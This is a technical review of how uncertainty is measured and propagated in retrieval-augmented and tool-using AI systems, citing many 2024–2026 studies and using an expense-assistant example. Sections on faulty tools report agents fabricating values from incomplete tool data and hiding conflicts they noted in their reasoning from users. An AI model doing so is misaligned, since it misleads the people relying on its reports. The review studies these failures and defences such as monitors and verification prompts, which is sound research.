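Nearly all the weight is on whether the document supports the final answer. An unsupported answer gets about four to six times the uncertainty of a supported one with the same original score.

With documents from Contriever, the correction raised the AUROC of Llama2-chat's semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. Gains for the four corrected scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. The correction requires a second run without the document and the extra checks.

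The better ranking comes mainly from lowering the uncertainty of supported answers. The factor is at most 1.20, so it cannot reverse a fall such as 0.320 to 0.128, which would take a factor of 2.5. After the correction, semantic entropy on Natural Questions satisfied the "negatively consistent" axiom in 32.5% of cases, compared with 33.8% before. The gains are also weak evidence for the axioms, because the search for k₁ to k₄ optimized for a high AUROC as well as for agreement with the axioms.

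The axioms assume that the document is factually correct and does not contradict itself about the question. They therefore do not cover false documents, where the correction can do harm. If the expense assistant reads last year's policy and answers "40 dollars", the document fully supports the answer, so the correction cuts the uncertainty by 70–80% even though the answer is wrong.

### Why another benchmark found the opposite

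Llama2-chat and Mistral-7B are old as well as small. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, tested the somewhat newer Llama-3.1-8B and found that irrelevant documents often made it less certain. They converted eight collections of tasks into multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single answer with a set of options:

1. Run the model on calibration questions with known answers, and note the probability it gives the correct option each time.
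2. Find the threshold that the correct option reaches on 90% of these questions.
3. For a new question, put every option that reaches the threshold into the set.

The set then contains the correct option about 90% of the time, and a larger set means more uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the set sizes from this method and from a variant that adds up the options' probabilities in order.

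To simulate a poor retriever, they added ten irrelevant documents to the ten the retriever had found. The tasks were ODEX (choosing a missing piece of Python code), LCA (choosing the message that describes a change to a program) and DialFact (judging whether evidence supports a claim from a conversation). The table shows the results for the simplest retrieval method.

| Task | Measure | No documents | Retrieved documents | Retrieved and irrelevant documents |
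|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX | Accuracy | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| | Set size | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| LCA | Accuracy | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| | Set size | 4.64 | 2.46 | 4.47 |
| DialFact | Accuracy | 47% | 72% | 47% |
| | Set size | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.36 |

The irrelevant documents had little effect on ODEX, which the model could mostly solve without help. On LCA and DialFact, they eliminated the gain from retrieval, and the sets grew.

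Part of the disagreement with Soudani and colleagues comes from the choice of baseline. They compared a random document with no document, while Nguyen and colleagues compared noisy retrieval with good retrieval. The two studies look more alike if we compare the table's last column with the column for no documents. On DialFact, the model was right exactly as often with noisy documents as with none, but its sets were smaller (2.36 against 2.55). On the other two tasks, noisy documents also made the sets slightly smaller, and accuracy was at most a point higher.

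Conformal prediction can also detect a drop in accuracy that Soudani and colleagues' scores can miss, because it uses the correct answers to the calibration questions, while their scores use only the model's outputs. Suppose a model always gives its top option 90% and the other two options 5% each, and the prediction sets must include the correct answer for nine questions in ten. If the top option is right on 95% of the calibration questions, the threshold for including an option is 90% and every set contains one option. If irrelevant documents lower the model's accuracy to 70%, the threshold has to drop to 5% and every set contains all three options, even though the model's confidence has not changed.

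Nguyen and colleagues probably recalculated the threshold for the noisy condition. Otherwise, the sets would have been unlikely to still contain the correct option 90–93% of the time with the irrelevant documents included, even on LCA, where accuracy fell by 54 points. The larger sets are a sound measure of the system's reduced reliability as a whole, but they do not show that the language model detected the problem.

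Comparing questions within one task gives a better idea of whether the model's confidence tracked its accuracy. On HealthVer, a collection of medical claims with three possible verdicts, Nguyen and colleagues separated the questions the model had answered correctly without documents from those it had answered wrongly. With retrieved documents, accuracy was 88% in the first group and 27% in the second, but the average set sizes were 2.59 and 2.69. The model's probabilities barely distinguished questions it usually got right from questions it usually got wrong.

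They also replaced DialFact's documents entirely with medical ones. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell from 27% to 24% and the sets shrank from 2.73 to 2.62. In a version of the test where the 8B model was also shown its earlier confidence in each option, its accuracy fell from 43% to 34% and the sets grew from 2.55 to 2.69. Purely irrelevant documents can therefore raise or lower certainty in these newer models, but the change is too small to serve as a warning.

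### Documents that lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (2024) found that when documents were on topic but did not contain enough information to answer the question, strong models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of *abstaining* (declining to answer).

In August 2026, Setiawan tested three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) on questions from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, where an answer usually requires combining two facts. To test retrieval that misses the answer, Setiawan gave the models the five passages that a retriever ranked highest among those without it. These passages are harder to recognize as unhelpful than random documents because they are about the right subject.

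The prompt limited the models to using only the passages. When it also included an instruction to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Without that instruction, most still answered fewer than 4%, though Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% on Natural Questions. So even small models can detect that an answer is missing if prompted to check.

When the prompt contained the correct passages, the instruction reduced the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers lost, 45.8% had been correct.

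Stated confidence is harder to interpret in this test because each response had only one confidence field, and the prompt did not specify whether it meant confidence in an answer or in the decision to abstain. The models usually gave low figures when they abstained, which is sensible if the figure refers to an answer. But Setiawan's calibration error counts abstaining as the correct response, so a low figure counts as underconfidence. With the instruction to abstain, the calibration error was 0.69, even though the models made the right decision almost every time.

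A related experiment in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) included a stronger model, GPT-5. It replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option in only 19% of cases, whereas it had answered 83% correctly when the correct option was present. Its average stated confidence fell far less, from 0.81 to 0.69. Confidence rose in the two small open models, from 0.91 to 0.97 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.987 to 0.998 in Mistral-7B.

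This is only indirect evidence about retrieval. The questions remained complete, and a model that knows the answer may pick the closest remaining option because exam questions normally have a correct one. Still, GPT-5's result suggests that a stronger model will not necessarily abstain when allowed to.

### Documents that are false

*ClashEval*, the older study in which GPT-4o often replaced a correct answer with a document's false one, measured which source a model followed. Setiawan's experiment also let the models abstain. For 532 of the questions, software changed the correct answer in a passage to a similar but wrong one. For example, in a passage about who sang a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The models received the altered passage with four others that did not contain the answer, so no other passage contradicted it.

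Setiawan compared three prompts and two additional checks:

| Prompt or check | Answered with a false passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason first about whether they are sufficient | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstains if its answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
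| Abstains if a passage contradicts its answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The instruction had almost eliminated answers when the passages lacked the needed information, but the model still answered 41.6% of questions when the passages contained false information. This is to be expected from the wording, which asks the model to decide whether the passages contain enough to answer the question, and a false passage does.

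Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions paired with a false passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted falsehood, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. With the right passage and no mention of abstaining, the models answered 53.3–72.8% of the questions correctly.

The models abstained more often on HotpotQA (81.7% on average) than on Natural Questions (52.4%). Setiawan suggests that replacing one name in a chain of two facts often breaks the connection between them, which the model can detect without having learned the correct answer. A Natural Questions passage can still make sense after a replacement, such as when one country replaces another as the winner of a cricket final. About 13% of the replacements in a sample of 200 were clumsy, such as a brewery in place of an empire. The main result held when these were removed from the sample.

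Setiawan concludes that a misleading passage makes the model sure of its wrong answer, but reports only the calibration error under false passages, not the average confidence of the answers. That error is again a mixture, because it counts both confident answers and hesitant abstentions as mistakes. It is still possible to work out a minimum for the answers. With no mention of abstaining, the models abstained on 41.8% of the questions and the calibration error was 0.843. An abstention can add at most 0.95 to the error, since Setiawan sorted confidence into ten bins and used the middle of each. All the abstentions together can therefore account for at most 0.418 × 0.95 ≈ 0.40. The other 0.45 or so must come from the 58.2% of questions that the models answered:

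average confidence of the answers ≥ (0.843 − 0.397) / 0.582 ≈ 0.77

The true average could be up to 0.05 lower because of the bins. Even so, almost none of these answers were correct, so the models were badly overconfident. For the prompt that told the models to abstain, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.44, so we can't tell how confident they were.

The two checks in the table use the model's memory as a second source. In one, the model answers again without the passages, and the system abstains if the two answers differ. In the other, a language-inference model checks each passage against the answer from memory. If the model has no answer from memory, or has one with low confidence, both checks accept the original response.

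These checks caught most of the false passages but also discarded many correct answers, because the models answered only 12.0% of the questions correctly from memory, without passages. Their stated confidence in the answers they did give from memory still averaged 91%, so the confidence requirement filtered out almost nothing.

Setiawan then tested Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with the true answer in place of the model's answer from memory. The second check now wrongly rejected 1.1% of the questions that the model could answer from correct passages, down from 30.5%. The share of false passages that got through stayed about the same, at 6.9% compared with 7.4%. No real system has the true answer available, but the experiment shows that comparison with a second source works well when that source is reliable. For the expense assistant, a register of current policies would be a better second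 source than the language model's memory.

All three models have at most 8 billion parameters, and Setiawan ran them in compressed form. A larger model has learned more facts, so it would catch more false statements about public matters. It would not have that advantage with a company's dinner limit, which was probably never in any training data.

### Predicting how useful a passage is

The methods described so far estimate uncertainty from the language model's output. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) instead train a second, much smaller model that uses the question and a passage to predict whether the language model will answer correctly.

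To create the training data, they give the language model one passage at a time and record two things about its answer: whether it is correct (a, which is 0 or 1) and how strongly the passage supports it (e, from 0 to 1). The passage's *utility* is the average of the two:

utility = (a + e) / 2

The small model learns to rank passages for the same question by utility and to predict whether the answer will be correct. In use, it scores each of the five retrieved passages, and the highest score becomes the system's confidence. So one good passage is enough for high confidence, even if the other four are irrelevant.

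A passage's utility depends on which language model uses it. A passage that lacks the answer can still be useful if it cues something the model learned in training. If the model misinterprets a passage, that passage is useless even when it contains the answer. The score therefore reflects both the retriever's errors and the language model's weaknesses, without separating them.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested the method with Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on six sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the three models for two of these sets, PopQA and RefuNQ. RefuNQ contains questions about things that do not exist.

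| Measure | PopQA | RefuNQ |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (as perplexity) | 0.59–0.83 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.79 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.75–0.85 | 0.62–0.68 |
| Passage utility | 0.84–0.86 | 0.80–0.82 |

The largest gains were on RefuNQ, where no passage can contain the answer. The language models' own scores were not far above chance there, but a small trained model could predict many of the failures from the passages. Across all six collections, passage utility was better than the probability of "True" in 14 of 18 comparisons, equal in one and worse in three. Passage utility also needs no sampled answers, whereas the version of the "True" method tested used ten samples and a prompt with 20 worked examples.

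The predictions were useful for deciding when to abstain. Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 65% when it answered all the questions and 74% when it answered only the 80% with the highest passage utility.

These results depend on suitable training data. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each language model and each collection, using questions with known answers. When they ranked the training passages only by how well they supported the answer, ignoring whether the answer was correct, the average AUROC for Gemma2-9B fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Taking the highest passage score is also better suited to questions that one passage can answer. If the expense assistant needs one page for the dinner limit and another for the rule on alcohol, the first page can score high even when the second is missing.

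The method has no special protection against false documents, and it was not tested on planted falsehoods. The predictor receives the same text as the language model, so it will score a well-written false passage as highly as a true one unless it has learned the fact. The definition of utility does not help either, because a wrong answer that the passage fully supports gets a utility of 0.5, the same as a correct answer that the passage does not support at all. If one false passage appears with four that lack the answer, as in Setiawan's experiment, the false one will probably have the highest score and determine the system's confidence.

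Retrieving again can raise some doubt about false documents. If a reworded query returns the current policy as well as the old one, the retrieved text contains conflicting limits of 40 and 60 dollars, and methods that vary the queries and documents use such differences. But if the collection contains only the old policy, every query will return the same limit, and the ignorance lies in the collection.

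## Faulty tools and sub-agents

The expense assistant's currency tool can fail by returning a timeout message or by returning last month's exchange rate in the usual format. The timeout is an *explicit error*, because the result shows that something went wrong. The old rate is a silent error, which the language model can detect only by judging whether the number is plausible.

Noticing an error is also different from recovering from it. The assistant might notice that a rate looks odd and use it anyway, or it might repeat the call for another reason and get the right rate without noticing that the first one was wrong. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks therefore doesn't measure whether the assistant noticed the error.

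### How often agents notice an error

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (October 2026), Kraishan measured noticing and recovery separately. The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark where an agent handles a series of user requests in simulated systems, such as a file store, a trading account or a travel service. Apart from the trials without a fault, each trial was set up so that one tool call would go wrong in one of four ways:

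- *timeout*, where the call returned a timeout error;
- *missing tool*, where the tool disappeared and the call returned a message that it was unavailable;
- *rejected parameter*, where the call failed as if someone had renamed one of its arguments;
- *silent corruption*, where the call succeeded but the content was wrong, such as a number that was 20–60% off or a list with an item missing.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning version and a non-reasoning one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan excluded 226 in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

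Another language model then read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told whether there had been a fault. Its labels matched a person's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both judged.

| Fault | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (the call succeeded) | 306 | 26.8% |
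| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Rejected parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% |

The three explicit errors require different responses, but agents noticed them almost equally often, in 91.3% of trials overall. They noticed silent errors 32.5 percentage points less often.

The first row matters because it shows how often agents report a problem when there is none. Without it, 58.8% would suggest that agents catch most silent errors. Suppose instead that an agent really detects the corruption in a share d of trials, and in the rest reports a problem as often as it does with a correct result:

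0.588 = d + (1 − d) × 0.268

This gives d ≈ 0.44, so agents may really detect fewer than half of the silent errors. The same calculation for explicit errors gives 0.88.

False alarms also make agents' comments less useful as a warning. If 100 of 1,000 tool results were silently wrong, agents would question about 59 of those 100, along with about 241 of the 900 correct ones. Only about one in five questioned results would be wrong. Treated as a yes-or-no score, agents' reactions have an AUROC of 0.66 for silent errors and 0.82 for explicit ones.

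### Noticing and recovering

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the agent left the simulated systems in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Because models sample their words, even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Recovery was close to this level after timeouts (59.6%), rejected parameters (59.2%) and silent corruption (60.4%). Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

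The high figure for silent corruption is less reassuring than it looks because the fault altered what the agent read, not the state of the system. An agent could leave the system in the correct state and still give the user a wrong number. For example, the expense assistant could file a claim in the right place but tell the employee the wrong dollar amount.

Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those where they did not. This comparison mixes different faults, and silent corruption is both hard to notice and easy to recover from. For the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. When Kraishan also accounted for the model, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

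Reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem an average of 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Yet they changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Kraishan suggests that the extra reasoning helps a model more with finding another course of action than with checking a value.

The measure may explain part of the pattern, because it depends on what the agent wrote. A reasoning model that noticed an error and changed course without saying so would count as not noticing. The gap also ranged across model families from 4.0 points for DeepSeek to 16.6 for Qwen3, and three pairs are too few to support a general rule.

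### Incomplete results that look complete

A silent error does the most harm when it ends up in the final answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases and injected nine kinds of fault. The agents were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-V4. Across 2,100 runs, 45.6% of the final answers were correct. Another 37.1% were honest failures, in which the agent reported that data was unavailable or gave no result. The remaining 17.3% were fabrications, in which the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

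When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. In one case, an agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content caused the difference by keeping the tool and the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable.

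The same agents fabricated more often when they had to act without written reasoning. The rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. This is compatible with Kraishan's result, because the prompt in that experiment told the ordinary models to work step by step too, so it did not compare reasoning with no reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often (5.5%), but its rate was still 27.2% with partial data.

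Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. The code checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool results and recalculated some totals. The monitor reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. If the agent receives only half the rows and adds them correctly, checking the total against those rows cannot reveal the error. The monitor also ran only after an explicit error, and it never ran in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

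### Whether a warning helps

Kraishan tried to help the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 notice silent errors by instructing them in the prompt to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The share of silent errors they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%, so the instruction made no measurable difference.

A similar warning worked in *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator had replaced a digit, changed the size of the number or reversed its sign. The models often copied the wrong result, even when they could solve the problem without help. The warning was a short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and that the model should verify its output.

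Newer models can also benefit from prompts about tool failure. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks that each required several tools. Their longer prompt warned that tools could fail, listed what to check in a result, and allowed the agent to stop and report a failure.

| Study | Instruction | Silent error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Check whether each result is as expected | Altered values | Errors noticed by Claude Haiku 4.5: 60.6% → 59.6% |
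| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Wrong arithmetic | Correct answers from GPT-3.5, with reasoning: 46% → 81%; from GPT-4: 86% → 89% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Check fields, values and types; stop if a step is impossible | Corrupted data, often implausible | Tasks completed by Gemini 3.1 Pro after a one-time fault: 6.75% → 43.25% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report missing data and never invent values | Incomplete data | Fabrications by four agents: 38% → 40% |

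These results suggest that a warning helps when the model has something to check the result against. In the broken-calculator test, the model could do the arithmetic itself. Sun and colleagues found that models rejected wrong results more often on problems they could solve, and did so much less often when the correct answer was above a million. Many of the faults Zhu and colleagues used were visible in the data, such as impossible values, contradictions and missing fields. If a table is plausible but incomplete, a model may have nothing to check it against.

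Another experiment by Sun and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to accept or reject the output of a simulated household robot's object detector and action planner. The models had a picture of the scene but could not recalculate the result. In seven of eight comparisons, the disclaimer changed their F1 score, which combines missed errors with false alarms, by no more than two points.

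Kraishan offers a different explanation. The models in the 2024 study judged a single result on request, while the agents in the 2026 study had to notice an error partway through a longer task. The weaker models in the 2024 study also had more room to improve. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

A warning can also make a model distrust everything. In the main calculator test every result was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have seemed good at spotting errors. When half the results were correct, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at accepting or rejecting them from 79% to 86% without written reasoning, but lowered it from 70% to 67% with reasoning. Smaller models in particular began to reject correct results.

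*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models by corrupting the output of a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent. On average, agents adopted the corrupted content more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Prompting the agents to verify results reduced adoption for all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

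Larger models still have this problem. Even with the longer prompt, the nine models Zhu and colleagues tested recovered from 81% of one-time explicit errors but only about 28% of one-time silent ones. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in tasks completed without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults.

A model does not always abandon a correct answer when a tool returns a wrong one. *ToolGate* (2026) had Qwen3-VL-30B answer questions about pictures before and after a tool call. In the 309 cases where its first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer 43 times (13.9%). But the expense assistant has no reliable estimate of today's exchange rate to compare with the tool's output.

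### Confidence after a search and after running code

The studies above measured what agents wrote or did, not their confidence scores. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues studied how tools change stated confidence. In their pilot study, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered questions without a tool, with a tool it was prompted to use, and with a tool after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful tool use. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

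For each setting, they averaged the model's confidence over the same questions, the ones it got wrong in all three settings, so a different mix of easy and hard questions cannot explain a change in confidence between settings.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy, no tool → trained with tool | Confidence in wrong answers, no tool → trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.948 |
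| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 63.4% → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.890 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 12.2% → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.868 |

Both tools improved accuracy after training, but search raised confidence in wrong answers and code lowered it. Prompting alone moved confidence in the same directions but reduced accuracy on the mathematics questions.

Despite the rise, training with search probably brought confidence closer to accuracy on average. On Natural Questions without a tool, the model was right 15.5% of the time and had a confidence of about 0.88 even in wrong answers, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was probably above 0.7. After training with search, the calibration error was 0.528, but confidence was higher on the questions where search had not helped.

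Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A Python interpreter returns an error message when code is malformed or crashes, which gives the model a reason for doubt. A search engine usually returns something even if it doesn't answer the question, and the model may treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

They acknowledge that code can produce a wrong result without an error message. If their explanation is correct, such silent errors should not lower confidence. The pilot did not test this, because it did not separate wrong answers that followed an error message from those that followed a clean run. It also tested the two tools on different questions, with models trained in different ways, so the type of tool was not the only difference.

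Other results suggest that how visible an error is matters more than the type of tool. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, 11.1% of runs ended in a fabrication when a program stopped with an error code, compared with 38.3% when a tool returned incomplete data. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, agents also adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from the code executor. A script that converts francs at an old exchange rate still runs, so no error message lowers the model's confidence.

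It is unclear whether search has the same effect on larger models. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks of search agents, including BrowseComp (2025), that reported higher calibration errors with tools than without. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) report more favorable results. They had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, estimate the probabilities of 150 events at five points in time, with and without web search.

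Search improved the overall Brier scores of all ten models but worsened the score in six of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political questions, it worsened the scores of seven of the ten models. Without search, GPT-5.2's Brier score on those questions was about equal to the prediction market's, and with search it was 48% higher. The Brier score penalizes misplaced confidence, but Lee and colleagues did not report confidence in wrong forecasts separately, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the pilot's.

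### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Xuan and colleagues also trained models to state better confidence figures. After each answer the model gives a confidence q, and the reward depends on both q and whether the answer is right. One existing method subtracts a Brier penalty:

R = Y − λ(q − Y)²

Y is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. The model therefore loses little reward by giving up on hard questions. If it has a probability p of being right and states q = p, its expected reward is p − λp(1 − p), which equals p² when λ = 1. An attempt with a 10% chance of success then has an expected reward of only 0.01, compared with 0.07 when λ = 1/3.

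Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

- right answer: R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: R = −β₂q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive, so a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the weights are equal, the expected reward is p + 2βpq − βq², which is highest when the stated confidence q equals the chance of success p. Reporting confidence honestly therefore still earns the most, and an attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward slightly above 0.10.

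The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B with search on Natural Questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separate rewards | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The full Brier penalty produced by far the best confidence scores, but accuracy fell by almost half. A model can be well calibrated even when it is often wrong, as long as it gives its wrong answers low confidence. Separate rewards improved calibration without reducing accuracy this way, though the calibration error of 0.303 is still large.

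The improvement carried over to factual questions from a dataset the model had not trained on, where the calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. Training with the Python interpreter reduced the error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024 problems. The largest trained model had 7 billion parameters.

This reward depends on the final answer, so the model learns about the search engine's typical mistakes as well as its own, but the reward cannot overcome interface collapse.

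### Sub-agents and lost uncertainty

An agent can also give part of its task to a *sub-agent*, a second language model with its own instructions and often its own tools. The agent that assigns the work is the *orchestrator*. In the expense assistant, a sub-agent might read the receipt and reply with the amount. Developers can measure the sub-agent's uncertainty by asking it for its confidence or comparing several of its replies, which they can't do with a currency tool.

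*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested whether a sub-agent's uncertainty reaches the orchestrator. The sub-agent answered a question and the orchestrator relayed the answer. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty measures to both agents, using three open models and tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating quantities and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty was only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was fixed. The paper calls this loss *vanishing uncertainty*.

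For example, the receipt sub-agent might read "36" in half of its samples and "86" in the other half, but send only "36" to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator then writes "36" in all of its own samples, agreement between samples is 0.5 for the sub-agent and 1 for the orchestrator.

Some correlation is likely even if no uncertainty passes between the agents, because both may find the same factual question hard and the orchestrator can estimate the risk from its own knowledge. The weak correlation suggests that this estimate is a poor substitute for the sub-agent's own uncertainty. It does not show how many errors the orchestrator misses, which also depends on how well the sub-agent's score predicts its mistakes.

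Passing on a tool's confidence score does not always help. In their robot experiment, Sun and colleagues added the score to the disclaimer. In seven of eight comparisons, the models' F1 scores were lower than with no disclaimer. Sun and colleagues suggest that a raw confidence score is hard for a model to interpret.

Errors can become harder to detect with each hand-off between agents. *The Hallucination Snowball* followed false figures as agents turned them into calculations, then prose, then approved conclusions. The probability that an error escaped detection was 24.6% at the first hand-off and 48.3% at the second. A raw figure is easier to check against its source than a sentence about "strong growth" based on that figure.

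Even a single agent can fail to report its own uncertainty. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, agents often made more tool calls after a corrupted result, and they sometimes questioned the result or even gave the correct answer in their written reasoning. They still passed the corrupted content on to the user and rarely mentioned the conflict. An expense assistant that behaved this way could note in its reasoning that 36 francs is too little for a three-course dinner, then approve the claim without telling the accountant.

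## Calculating the uncertainty of the whole chain

A language model that receives only "€700" cannot account for the receipt reader's uncertainty about the 7, but software outside the model can, by collecting the reader's alternative readings, running the language model on each one and combining the results. The software includes the reader's uncertainty in a separate figure for the whole system, so the language model's own confidence doesn't change.

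### Multiplying accuracies

The simplest calculation multiplies the components' accuracies. If the reader, the retriever and the language model are each right 90% of the time, the product is 0.9³ = 72.9%. For six such components it is 53.1%.

Multiplying the components' accuracies assumes that their errors are independent and that any single error makes the final answer wrong. Independence often fails because one cause can affect several components. A dark photograph may hide both the amount and the name of the city, which the retriever needs to find the right policy. If each of the three components is right on 90% of claims, all three could be right on as few as 70%, if they never fail on the same claim, or as many as 90%, if they always fail together. To avoid assuming independence, developers can multiply the reader's accuracy by the retriever's accuracy on correctly read receipts, and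 so on down the chain.

The second assumption ignores later correction. Let p be the reader's accuracy, a the share of right decisions when the amount is right, and b the share when it is wrong:

accuracy of the chain = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose p is 0.90 and a is 0.95. Suppose also that b is 0.40, because the dish prices sometimes reveal the error and a wrong amount is often on the same side of the limit as the true one. The chain is then right on 89.5% of claims. Multiplying p by a leaves out the last term and gives 85.5%.

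A similar rule combines the standard deviations (σ) of numerical errors that add up. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives √(σ₁² + σ₂²) for two independent stages and σ₁ + σ₂ as the worst case. In its example, two chained agents' evaluation scores have standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.065, so the formulas give 0.072 and 0.096. In its simulations, the chain's true standard deviation was between the results of the two formulas whenever the stages' errors were positively correlated.

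Neither rule helps much with a single expense claim. The product of accuracies is the same whether the receipt is sharp or folded. The rule for standard deviations doesn't fit a yes-or-no decision, where an error of 10 francs matters only if it moves the amount across the limit.

### Own and propagated variance

The *law of total variance* handles both problems. Let A be the artifact from the upstream component, and let Y be 1 if the assistant approves the claim and 0 if it rejects it. Then

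Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | A)] + Var(E[Y | A])

The first term, the downstream model's own variance, measures how much the model's decision varies for a fixed amount, averaged over the possible amounts. The second, the propagated variance, measures how much the probability of approval changes from one amount to another.

Suppose an employee submits a hotel bill in euros, and the first digit could be a 7 or a 1.

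| Reading | Reader's probability | Language model's probability of approving | Variance of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €700 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| €100 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The rest follows from the table:

- probability of approval: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42
- total variance: 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436
- own variance: 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.09
- propagated variance: 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.42)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.42)² = 0.1536

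The reader's uncertainty therefore accounts for 63% of the variance. If the reader passes on only "€700", the language model rejects the claim with a probability of 90%. Including both readings lowers the probability of rejection to 58%.

A component's doubt adds to the propagated variance only if it affects the decision. If the alternative to €700 were €900, and the language model approved either amount with a probability of 0.1, the propagated variance would be zero, however unsure the reader was.

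The two terms also depend on each other. If a better language model always rejected €700 and always approved €100, its own variance would fall to zero, but the propagated variance would rise to 0.24, so the total would hardly change. A clear photograph would reduce the total to 0.09.

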